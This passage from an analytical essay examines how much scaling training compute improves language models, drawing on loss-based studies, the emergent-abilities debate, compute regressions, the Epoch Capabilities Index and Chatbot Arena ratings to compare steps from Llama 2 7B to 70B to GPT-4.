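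Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether the average is still a good guide. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of each model, recorded its loss and gave it 12 tests. If size had an effect of its own, a 32B model early in training should do better than a 1.5B model with the same loss late in training.

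On a graph of score against loss, the three sizes fell on one curve for each test. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, largely did the same. So did the first generation of Llama, from 7B to 65B, except for the 65B model in roughly the first tenth of its training. Du and colleagues had to read the Llama values off Meta's published graphs, and they suspect that smoothing in those graphs caused the mismatch.

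This supports the original commenter's choice to define effective compute by loss. If models with the same recipe and the same loss also get the same scores, then the compute needed to reach a given loss is a fair measure of the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

However, the rule seems to hold only among models trained with the same recipe. Du and colleagues cite one study in which a lower loss did not always mean better results once the training text changed, and another in which different architectures with the same loss performed differently after fine-tuning. The rule also can't be used to rank Llama 2 against GPT-4, because their losses aren't comparable.

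Meta used the relation between loss and scores to forecast Llama 3.1 405B's result on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, before training the model. It trained small models with up to 1e22 FLOP and fitted a straight line relating compute to the loss on the correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the percentage of questions answered correctly, adding the Llama 2 models to cover the upper part of the curve. The forecast was only slightly too low, although the 405B model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small models.

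The S-shape helps explain the uneven gains in the tables. A steady fall in loss adds few points near the bottom and top of the curve and many in the middle. MATH was near the bottom for Llama 2 and in the middle for Llama 3.1, so the first step in size added 11 points for Llama 2 and 21 for Llama 3.1. GSM8K was in the middle for Llama 2 and near the top for Llama 3.1 after post-training.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

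Some scores stay at the level of guessing across a wide range of model sizes and then rise sharply. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Nobody can extrapolate such an ability from models that show no sign of it, which limits forecasts like those in the LessWrong conversation.

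Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a test counts it only if all ten are right. If the model's accuracy on each token rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, its test score rises from 0.6% to 11% to 60%. The score appears to jump even though accuracy on each token improved fairly evenly. A metric that gives partial credit would show that steady improvement instead of a jump.

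Llama 2's coding scores depend heavily on the metric. With one attempt per problem, the 7B model solves 12.8% of HumanEval and the 70B model solves 29.9%. When Touvron and colleagues allowed 100 attempts and counted a problem as solved if any of them worked, the scores rose to 45.6% for the 7B model and 89.0% for the 70B model. So the 7B model can write a working program for many problems that it usually gets wrong on a single attempt.

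Du and colleagues tested the objection on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam. Scores on both stayed at about 25%, the level of guessing among four options, until pre-training loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. Scores on GSM8K and its Chinese translation also began rising at about 2.2. Scores on the other eight tests, which were generally easier, improved from the start. All 28 of the smaller models stayed close to chance on the four hard tests.

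They then replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the right option, which can change by any small amount, but this also stayed flat until about 2.2. A third measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all four options, and it improved earlier. But a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75 (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²), and the models were no better than that before the threshold. The score improved early because the models stopped favouring wrong options at random, though they still couldn't identify the right one.

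This seems to be good evidence that the choice of metric doesn't create every jump. Wei and colleagues' claim still holds in a weaker form, where the threshold is a level of loss rather than a number of parameters. A small model can reach that threshold if it is trained on enough good text. For example, Du and colleagues point out that the first Llama 13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU, even though GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained with more compute.

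Schaeffer's objection also still holds, because a sharp rise on an all-or-nothing test is weak evidence of a sharp rise in ability. The probability of the right option may also be too crude a measure. To choose the letter C, a model has to connect an answer with its label, and it might know something about the answer before it can do that. This wouldn't explain the results on GSM8K, which has no lettered options.

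The dispute matters less than it seems for the steps from 7B to 70B and on to GPT-4. Llama 2 7B was already above chance on MMLU and solved some GSM8K problems, so most of the improvement on both tests came after any threshold. The LSAT's logical reasoning section is a better candidate for a sudden ability, but the 13B model scored 41.0%, so even there the improvement looks more steep than sudden. Performance on the logic puzzles might improve sharply somewhere beyond 70B, or never. Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee of further thresholds at larger scales.

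### Demanding formats and small models

A test score depends on both the ability being tested and the ability to take the test. Developmental psychologists have long had this problem with children, who may fail because they don't understand the question. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether small models have the same disadvantage.

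They tested 13 models from five families, including Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, all without post-training. Each ability had an easy and a demanding format:

- To test reasoning by analogy, they showed a pattern of digits with a gap. The model either had to write the missing digits or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the listed alternatives.
- To test resistance to tempting wrong answers, they used puzzles such as this one: a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The obvious price for the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50. The two formats were the same as for the digits.
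- To test word prediction, they either read off the probability of the final word in a passage or asked the model in words what should come next.
- To test grammar, they either compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect sentence or asked the model which was correct.

The demanding format usually lowered scores, especially for smaller models. This interaction between size and format was statistically significant for analogies (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, only just, grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for the puzzles, where larger models generally did no better because they strongly preferred the tempting answer. In most comparisons, the gap between formats narrowed little or not at all as Pythia models got larger. Hu and Frank suggest this may be because the Pythia models were trained on about a tenth as much text as the others.

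A similar pattern appeared within a single model, OLMo 7B, which improved earlier in training on the easy formats than on the demanding ones. An ability can therefore seem to appear at a larger size, or later in training, just because the test format is demanding. This is another reason to be careful with claims of sudden abilities.

If this holds for ordinary benchmarks, part of the gap between Llama 2 7B and 70B comes from how well each model handles the test. Film-review labelling fits this well, since two worked examples nearly closed the gap there. But Llama 2's other results are mixed. On SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, the 70B model's lead over the 7B shrinks from 13.5 points without examples to 9.4 with five. On Natural Questions, it grows from 8.9 points without examples to 14.8 with 64. Examples make the format clearer, but a larger model may also learn more from them.

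Whether to correct for this depends on the question. The demands of the format get in the way for a psychologist who wants to know what a model has learned about grammar. But a small model's failure to understand a request or write the answer down properly is a real limitation for someone who wants routine instructions carried out, because those two steps are most of the task.

### Other differences between the sizes

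Even within a family, scale isn't quite the only difference, because Meta used the 405B model to improve the two smaller ones during post-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that both smaller models got significantly better at coding when trained on examples written by a stronger model, while the 405B model gained nothing from its own examples and could even get worse. Such data helped it only after Meta ran the generated programs and let the model correct its mistakes. The smaller models' scores after post-training therefore partly reflect the 405B model's compute, so the gaps between the sizes understate what scale adds.

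The scores before post-training are a cleaner guide to what scale adds. Post-training narrows the gap between 8B and 70B from 21 points to 16 on MATH, but slightly widens it on MMLU-Pro, from 17 to 18. Training on written-out solutions may teach problem-solving methods more easily than knowledge. On GSM8K the gap falls from 26.5 points to 10.6, but mostly because the 70B model reaches 95% and has little room left to improve. The 70B model's odds of answering correctly are 3.8 times the 8B model's before post-training and 3.6 times after.

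Scores near 100% hide differences, especially between the largest models. After post-training, the 8B, 70B and 405B models average 74.1%, 87.9% and 93.5% across the American Advanced Placement exams for school students, but both larger models score 100% on biology and psychology. Single exams are also too short to rank models reliably. On calculus, for example, the 70B model scores slightly below the 8B model, with a margin of error of 16 points either way.

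Test questions that appear in the training text can widen the gap between model sizes. Meta searched its training text for overlaps and estimated how much they raised each score by comparing results on the whole test with results on the questions that had no overlap. For AGIEval, the estimate was 8.5 points for the 8B model and 19.9 for the 70B model. If those estimates are right, most of the 17-point gap between the two models comes from the larger one's better memory for text it has seen. But 98% of the AGIEval questions overlapped, so the estimates depend on the few that didn't. For MATH and GSM8K, the effect was close to zero at all three model sizes, so the mathematics scores are more trustworthy. Meta couldn't get a usable estimate for MMLU or HumanEval.

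Every size in a family was trained on about the same amount of text, so these results show the effect of adding parameters, not text. Meta reported when it released the first Llama 3 models that about 200 billion tokens would have been compute-optimal for an 8B model. Yet both the 8B and the 70B model kept improving up to 15 trillion tokens, gaining roughly the same amount from each doubling of the text. If Du and colleagues are right that scores follow loss, a model's abilities depend little on whether more parameters or more text lowered the loss.

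## What statistics across released models show

Most model families have only three or four sizes, which leaves few points for measuring the effect of compute. But hundreds of other models have known sizes and test scores. Researchers can use regression to fit a line to all of these models, plotting test score against training compute on a log scale. The slope of the line is the average gain in score associated with ten times the compute.

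Models with more compute usually differ in other ways too, so the slope usually doesn't measure the effect of scale alone. Suppose a rich company trains a model with 100 times the compute of a poor company's model, and its better text and methods are worth another factor of 10. The difference in scores then reflects 3 OOM of effective compute, but the graph shows only 2 OOM of raw compute, so the slope is 50% too steep. The slope is too flat if small recent models had better methods than large old ones. A careful regression therefore adds terms for each developer and each release period, so that in effect it compares models that the same company released at about the same time.

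### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used this design on 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. Most of the scores come from a public leaderboard for open models. The test is MMLU-Pro, and Mertens and colleagues rescaled the scores so that guessing earns zero. They fitted this equation:

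ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the rescaled score, and the left side is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. C is training compute, calculated as 6ND. Models from the same release period, of which there are three, share a period effect δ, and models from the same developer share a developer effect ν. ε is the remainder for each model, and β₀ is a constant.

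The slope β is 0.79, so each order of magnitude (OOM) of compute multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or 2.2. A model that scores 30% has odds of 0.43. Adding one OOM, the step in raw compute from Llama 2 7B to 70B, raises the odds to 0.94 and the score to 49%. Adding another 1.4 OOM, the estimated step to GPT-4, multiplies the odds by 3.0 and raises the score to 74%.

These figures are quite uncertain. The standard error of the slope is 0.19, which gives a 95% range of about 0.4 to 1.2 and a final score between 54% and 88%. The slope also varies with compute. Among models from the ten largest or best-known developers, it is 1.10 for the half with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more. With a slope of 0.47, the model in the example would go from 30% to 41% and then to 57%.

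The lower slope for large models seems to be real. Llama 3.1's MMLU-Pro scores, rescaled the same way, rise by 0.84 log-odds per OOM from 8B to 70B and by 0.45 from 70B to 405B, nearly matching the regression's 0.79 and 0.47. Because the Llama figures come from a single recipe, the match is also some reassurance that differences between developers haven't badly distorted the regression's slope.

The regression can also estimate how much of GPT-4's lead over Llama 2 70B comes from compute. GPT-4 version 0125 scored 64.8% in Meta's comparison, or 61% after rescaling. Llama 2 70B's rescaled score is 30.2%, which leaves a gap of 1.28 in log-odds. A compute difference of 1.4 OOM would produce 86% of that gap at a slope of 0.79 and 51% at a slope of 0.47. Because version 0125 was an update, scale probably explains a larger share of the original GPT-4's lead.

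### Efficiency gaps between developers and models

Mertens and colleagues convert the other terms into compute by dividing them by the slope, 0.79. The period effect for the latest models is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is 7.5, so a model from early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match one from late 2024. That is roughly 3.5× a year, within the range of earlier estimates of efficiency gains.

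The developer effects are larger and harder to interpret. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much from its compute, and Microsoft and Nvidia about 60 times as much. Distillation probably explains part of Nvidia's figure. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, one of the models in the data, by cutting down a larger model and retraining the result with the larger model as its teacher, and the compute figure covers only the retraining.

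OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers is about 10× and Meta's is about 5×, which would put OpenAI ahead of Meta by a factor of two. But the standard error for OpenAI is almost as large as the effect, so the regression can't show whether OpenAI's methods were better than Meta's. This is one of the main uncertainties about the step from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.

Models from the same developer differ widely too. After controlling for compute, developer and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. That is 1.6 orders of magnitude, more than the increase in raw compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4, so comparing two models gives only weak evidence about scale. On the hardest problems in the MATH test, the gap is 186 times.

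Part of this spread comes from what people did to the models after pre-training. On the leaderboard, 770 of the entries are versions of 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues credited each version with its base model's training text, so two versions of the same base model can have the same compute but very different scores. The data therefore contain far fewer than 809 independent compute figures.

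Across all the models, compute explains 32% of the variation in log-odds, differences between developers explain 14%, and 47% remains unexplained. Among the major developers' models alone, compute explains 45%.

### The claim about the best models

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the highest-scoring models' performance to scale. They split each model's log-odds into the equation's terms and calculated the share from compute, which was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

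A share of this kind depends on the amount of compute from which counting starts. The two published figures are consistent with starting at about 1e18 FLOP, which is tiny for a language model. Starting at 1e21 FLOP would lower them to about 62% and 84% on the same data.

According to the regression, scale explains more than the entire improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The log-odds rose by 2.5 in total. The estimated contributions were 2.9 from compute, 0.7 from shared progress in methods, 0.3 from the change of developer and −1.3 from GPT-4.5's poor efficiency for an OpenAI model.

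That result relies on a compute figure for GPT-4.5 that is almost certainly too high. The paper puts Llama 2 70B at 10^23.9 FLOP, which agrees with Meta's numbers, and GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 (4e27), nearly 5,000 times as much. The GPT-4.5 figure is about six times the top of the range implied by the model's reported chips and training time, and eight times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. For 16 models, mostly closed ones, the paper takes its data on size and training text from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that publishes its own estimates. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain, and used them because they found no other source.

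The table recalculates scale's share of the improvement with the lower compute estimates.

| GPT-4.5 training compute (FLOP) | OOM above Llama 2 70B | Scale's share, slope 0.79 | Scale's share, slope 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4e27 (Mertens and colleagues) | 3.7 | 115% | 68% |
| 7e26 (top of the range from chips and time) | 2.9 | 91% | 54% |
| 9e25 (bottom of that range) | 2.0 | 63% | 37% |

At 4e27 FLOP, GPT-4.5 looks very inefficient for an OpenAI model, with a penalty of 1.3 log-odds. The lower compute figures of 9e25 to 7e26 FLOP shrink that penalty to between zero and 0.7.

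Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models and again concluded that scale was the main factor. The slope hardly changed, but the best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, whose compute figure of 10^25.8 FLOP has a different problem. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek reports training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula 6ND gives almost exactly the paper's figure if N is all 671 billion parameters. If N is only the active parameters, the compute is 3.3e24 FLOP, 18 times less.

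DeepSeek V3's score of 73.2% is 1.8 log-odds above Llama 2 70B's. (The paper's table gives 2.5, apparently carried over from GPT-4.5, and its four components add up to only 1.2.) Scale would account for 1.5 of the 1.8 with the paper's compute figure but less than 0.5 with the corrected one, so the correction lowers its share from about 80% to about 25%. The corrected share may be too low, because inactive parameters can add to the knowledge a model stores without adding to the FLOP used.

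The slope seems sound, at least for models up to the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but the claim that scale's share is 80% to 90% does not. That share depends heavily on which two models one compares. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models because their data didn't include the compute used in reasoning, and adding them makes progress at the frontier appear less dependent on scale.

### Newer models and preparation for the test

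Regressions like this one treat a newer model's advantage at equal compute as progress in methods. The advantage may also come from more training on the kind of question in the test. Developers may include question-and-answer examples in pre-training, or choose the mix of training text that gives the best benchmark scores. This isn't cheating, because it doesn't require training on the test questions themselves.

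Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models from before and after November 2023, about when developers' reports began to mention such practices. The regression for each test was

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy and C is training compute. Accuracy stays at r, the score from guessing, until log C passes the threshold c, and then rises with log C at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute.

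The advantage was 7 points on MMLU's exam questions and 19 points on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. At the rate Llama 2 improved from 7B to 70B, gains of that size would take about two to three times as much compute.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Older models improved a lot, including some that had scored no better than guessing, while newer ones gained little. Afterwards θ was small and no longer statistically significant, but scores still rose with compute.

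In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of only the older models on the practice material and left the originals unchanged. The copies outperformed the originals by about as much as the newer models had. When the researchers then trained both groups further on practice material, the gap disappeared again. The main result also held on five harder benchmarks and for 36 instruction and chat models.

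Memorised test questions seem to be a weaker explanation. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by the probability a model assigns to each answer's full text, and on these tests newer models had no clear advantage over older ones. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models did better. They had apparently improved at answering lettered multiple-choice questions.

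This casts doubt on the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues attribute to shared progress. MMLU-Pro is also a multiple-choice test, and the whole gain appears at about the time the new practices spread. Their period effect is 0.70 for models from October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.69 for later ones, so it shows no further growth. Some of the gain may therefore come from better preparation for the test. If so, scale would matter more to the underlying ability than the test scores suggest.

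The result probably doesn't extend to all progress in methods. Task-specific training can make up for a weaker model only where suitable data exists, and a user with an unusual task may have none. The main comparison also included no model larger than 70B, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-4's lead over Llama 2 70B would remain if both models had the same task-specific training.

Training on the test task also affects the dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly. The more models had trained on the task, the smaller the model size at which MMLU scores began to rise above guessing, and the smoother the rise. The threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU may therefore be partly a threshold for handling the question format.

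### A few abilities behind many tests

The regressions so far each use a single test. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto asked whether different tests mostly measure the same thing in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families and applied principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible.

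The first sum captured nearly 80% of the variation. It is close to an average of all the tests, so a model that does well on one usually does well on the rest. The second sum emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mostly coding. Together, the three sums captured about 97% of the variation.

Within each family, the first component rises in an almost straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with a fit (R²) above 0.9. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a line fits three to five points fairly easily. But the pattern held even for families trained mostly on code or on many languages. The families differ in how high and how steep their lines are:

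S = θ × log(C) + v

S is the model's position on the common ability scale, and θ and v are specific to the family. If v is higher, the same compute produces a better model. A regression on raw compute alone mixes these family differences with the effect of scale. Ruan and colleagues predicted the performance of larger models much less accurately from raw compute than from S.

Ruan and colleagues also convert S back into compute, using the line for Llama 2 to estimate how many FLOP a Llama 2 model would need to match another model's ability. The result is effective compute measured by benchmarks instead of loss, with Llama 2 as the reference method. This works for closed models too, because it needs only their benchmark scores.

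To test their scale, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then used it to predict the scores of 30 larger ones. For arithmetic tasks, they used a lower compute cutoff. The predictions were accurate even on tasks that earlier work had called emergent, where scores followed a steep but smooth curve. They also accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks over many steps as an agent, using data from weaker models and GPT-4's ordinary benchmark scores.

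GPT-4's skill as an agent was therefore about what one would expect from its other abilities. But the analysis uses only GPT-4's scores, so it doesn't show where those abilities came from.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ruan and colleagues needed scores for every model on the same tests, which becomes impossible when the models span a longer period. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU and its o4-mini 99% on HumanEval, so these tests hardly distinguish recent models. The harder tests that replaced them are of little use for measuring Llama 2, because it would fail nearly all the questions.

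The Epoch AI Capabilities Index (ECI) puts old and new tests on one scale by using results from models that were tested on both. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, with scores scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores matter. The scores below are from Epoch AI's September 2026 edition.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Training compute, OOM above Llama 2 70B |
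|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 98.4 | 89.3–105.2 | −1.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 113.6 | 106.0–117.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 115.4 | 104.2–121.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 125.5 | 120.1–127.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 | 2.0 to 2.9 |
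| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | unknown |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 | unknown |

Llama 2 70B scores 15 points higher than Llama 2 7B, and GPT-4 scores 13 points higher than Llama 2 70B. Scale alone could explain nearly all of GPT-4's lead on this index. Llama 3.1 8B is close to Llama 2 70B in both score and compute, and 1.4 OOM more compute within the Llama 3.1 family adds about 12 points. As before, the comparison favours scale because the 8B model is heavily over-trained.

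The individual scores are too uncertain for more than a rough match. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's scores, Llama 2 7B scored 94.5, which made the gap between Llama 2 7B and 70B 19 points instead of 15. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.9, four points below the March version. That difference is a third of GPT-4's lead over Llama 2 70B.

Ho and colleagues estimated how much capability rose with compute within three model families, using their original capability scale. Ten times the compute added 0.41 units in the first Llama family, 0.46 in Llama 2 and 0.28 in Llama 3.1. They couldn't explain the low figure for Llama 3.1 and knew of no distillation in its smaller models. Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones, which may be part of the reason.

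At the average of these slopes, GPT-4.5's lead of 0.49 over GPT-4 corresponds to 1.3 OOM, or about 18 times the compute. This is within the range estimated from chips and training time, whereas LifeArchitect.AI's figure would imply 190 times. The true factor may be less than 18, because OpenAI probably improved its methods in the two years between the models.

A single capability score also leaves out differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which tests locating photographs, while Gemini models did the reverse. Still, the score predicted most benchmarks well. It also correlated strongly (R² of 0.85) with the length of software task that models can complete, a measure that wasn't among the benchmarks.

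### Why there is no slope for 2026 models

Claude Fable 5 scores 36 points more than GPT-4. Llama 3.1 gained about 8 points per order of magnitude of compute between its smallest and largest models. At that rate, gaining 36 points from scale alone would take 4.6 orders of magnitude, or roughly 40,000 times GPT-4's compute. Grok 4 used about 24 times GPT-4's compute. Better methods, text and post-training must therefore account for much of the improvement. Epoch AI's trend lines are consistent with this. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, and the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024.

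This doesn't show how much ten times the compute would add to a 2026 model. Measuring that requires compute figures for several models with similar recipes, and developers of closed models rarely publish them. When it introduced the index, Epoch AI said that compute data were much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and that it tested small models less often. A line fitted to the few models with compute figures would mostly reflect which companies disclose them.

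Training compute is also a less complete measure than it was in 2023. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are about 0.04 orders of magnitude apart in estimated training compute, but 8 points apart on the index. A regression on total compute can't explain that gap, because it counts a FLOP spent on reasoning training the same as one spent on predicting text.

Comparing models within a current product line doesn't isolate the effect of scale. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano score 156.5, 149.3 and 146.3, but OpenAI hasn't published their sizes or the amount of text they trained on. Alibaba discloses more about its Qwen 3.5 models, whose names include the number of active parameters. The Plus version has 17 billion and scores 147.2, and the Flash version has 3 billion and scores 144.0. If both trained on the same number of tokens, the slope would be about 4 points per OOM, close to the 4.5 points between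 Llama 3.1 70B and 405B. But the 90% intervals of the two Qwen scores overlap, and the slope would understate the effect of scale if Alibaba used a larger model to train the smaller one.

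## What users, voters and exam scores show

The LessWrong commenter called the improvement from 7B to 70B and on to GPT-4 "subjective", meaning that people notice it when they use the models. Benchmarks test this only indirectly, because most of their questions have one right answer, while people also ask chatbots for advice, stories and explanations. Chatbot Arena, a public website, covers such requests by letting visitors enter their own prompts and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers.

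### How votes become ratings

LMSYS, the research group that launched the Arena in May 2023, took its rating system from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins a vote is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 100-point lead means a 64% win rate, and a 400-point lead means 91%. Win rates depend only on the gap between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change them.

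In chess, a player's rating changes after each game by K × (result − expected result), where K sets the size of the change. With K at 4, a language model with a 59% chance of winning gains 1.6 points if it wins and drops 2.4 if it loses. Recent games count for more, which makes sense for people who improve with practice, but most language models stay the same from one vote to the next. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that make all the votes most probable, regardless of their order. The ratings hardly changed, but the margins of error became more reliable.

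LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so a 59% win rate could mean that the better model wins 44% of votes outright, loses 26% and ties 30%.

### The two steps in votes

Hugging Face's *leaderboard table 20231108* (2023) is an unofficial copy of the Arena's ratings from 8 November 2023, when the Arena listed all three of the commenter's models. A second unofficial copy on Hugging Face has the ratings from 21 March 2025. Ratings depend on which other models are in the Arena, so the table compares models only within one list. The win rates come from the formula, and the last column uses raw compute.

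| Step | Ratings from | Ratings | Win rate of the larger model | Points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B to 70B | November 2023 | 1008 to 1072 | 59% | 64 |
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 | November 2023 | 1072 to 1169 | 64% | 69 |
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4, March version | December 2023 | 1069 to 1201 | 68% | 94 |
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4, June version | December 2023 | 1069 to 1153 | 62% | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | March 2025 | 1176 to 1248 | 60% | 77 |
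| Llama 3.1 70B to 405B | March 2025 | 1248 to 1268 | 53% | 26 |

Voters would prefer Llama 2 70B to the 7B model about three times in five. That advantage is modest, although the commenter called the improvement clear. Someone who used both models for a week would probably still notice it, because they would see many answers.

The November ratings support the idea that the two steps are similar. They rise by 64 points per OOM from 7B to 70B and by 69 from 70B to GPT-4. Llama 2 13B, at 1026, is almost exactly on the same line. In effective compute, the first rate falls to 51 points per OOM because the 7B model is over-trained, while the second stays at 69.

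The match is less exact than it looks, because the November list combined two versions of GPT-4. When LMSYS separated them in December, the March version was 49 points ahead of the June one. LMSYS suggested three possible reasons: the mix of visitors had changed, the March version had never faced the newer models, or people really preferred it. LMSYS then put the March version back in the Arena, where it still did well in 1,000 new votes. By March 2025 the gap between the versions was 23 points. Estimates of the step to GPT-4 can therefore differ quite a lot for the same training compute.

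Llama 3.1's gains from scale slow more sharply in votes than in test scores. In votes, the step from 70B to 405B adds a third as many points per OOM as the step from 8B to 70B, or two fifths as many per OOM of effective compute. On MMLU, the odds of a right answer grow almost as fast in the second step as in the first. Voters may have trouble telling two good answers apart.

The measured gap also depends on who votes and on which prompts. In the Arena's November list, GPT-4's 60-point lead over GPT-3.5 implies a win rate of 59%. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives 70.2% for the same two models, based on people OpenAI asked to compare answers to prompts from its users. That win rate corresponds to a lead of 149 points, more than twice the Arena gap.

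### What else moves votes

Many Arena prompts are too easy to separate the models. When LMSYS sorted 50,000 prompts by topic, it found role-play, story writing and programming advice. One of its examples asks for five suggestions on writing software with fewer bugs. Llama 2 7B could probably answer that well enough that voters would see little difference between its answer and a larger model's. If half of all prompts are like this and voters split evenly on them, Llama 2 70B's overall win rate of 59% over 7B would mean 68% on the harder half, and GPT-4's 64% over Llama 2 70B would mean 77%.

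After Llama 3 70B was released in April 2024, users of the English-language Arena ranked it level with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) examined why, including whether harder prompts changed the order. By March 2025, Llama 3 70B was 50 points behind the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and 41 behind Claude 3 Opus. The March 2025 list covers all languages, which may account for some of the difference from the earlier ranking.

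Voters also reward presentation. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined why GPT-4o mini had reached the Arena's top three, much higher than people would expect from its ability. The model used many lists and line breaks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost some votes by refusing requests. In the March 2025 copy of the leaderboard, GPT-4o mini is 4 points ahead of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the same copy's style-adjusted ranking, that version of Claude is 20th and GPT-4o mini is 39th.

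Post-training alone can raise a model's score by nearly as much as a whole step up in scale. OpenChat 3.5 and Mistral 7B Instruct both started from Mistral 7B, so their pre-training was essentially the same. In November 2023, OpenChat scored 1066 and Mistral's own version scored 1013. That 53-point gap is most of the 64 points between Llama 2 7B and 70B. At a larger size, Nvidia gave Llama 3.1 70B its own post-training, and the result scored 1268, the same as Llama 3.1 405B. After the adjustment for style, though, Nvidia's version ranked 54th and the 405B model 23rd. This suggests that much of what voters liked was presentation.

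Some developers have tuned models for the Arena itself. Its operators said that Meta had customised one Llama 4 entry to suit human preferences, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Researchers also found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best result gets a higher score even if the variants' scores differ only by chance.

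These distortions matter a great deal for comparisons with GPT-4, but less within a family, where one company has given every size similar post-training. In March 2025, the original GPT-4 led Llama 3.1 8B by just 10 Arena points, though the smaller model had about one twenty-ninth of its training compute and scored 20 points lower on MMLU before post-training. With the style adjustment, GPT-4 ranked 64th, close to Llama 3.1 70B at 59th, and the 8B model fell to 106th. The October 2025 *Leaderboard Overview* from LMArena, the Arena's new name, has much the same order: Llama 3.1 70B is 131st, GPT-4 132nd, Llama 3.1 8B 180th and Llama 2 70B 195th.

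### One standard deviation per order of magnitude

A win rate measures one model's lead over another, but not how large that lead is by human standards. Exams can show this because thousands of people take them and the distribution of their scores is known. Ryan Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses exams to estimate what ten times the effective compute adds.

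Greenblatt converted each model's percentile into standard deviations (SD) and subtracted one from the other. The SD measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, someone 1 SD above average beats 84% of test-takers. On the LSAT, GPT-3.5 was at about the 40th percentile, or 0.25 SD below average, and GPT-4 without image input was at about the 83rd, or 0.95 SD above, a gain of 1.2 SD.

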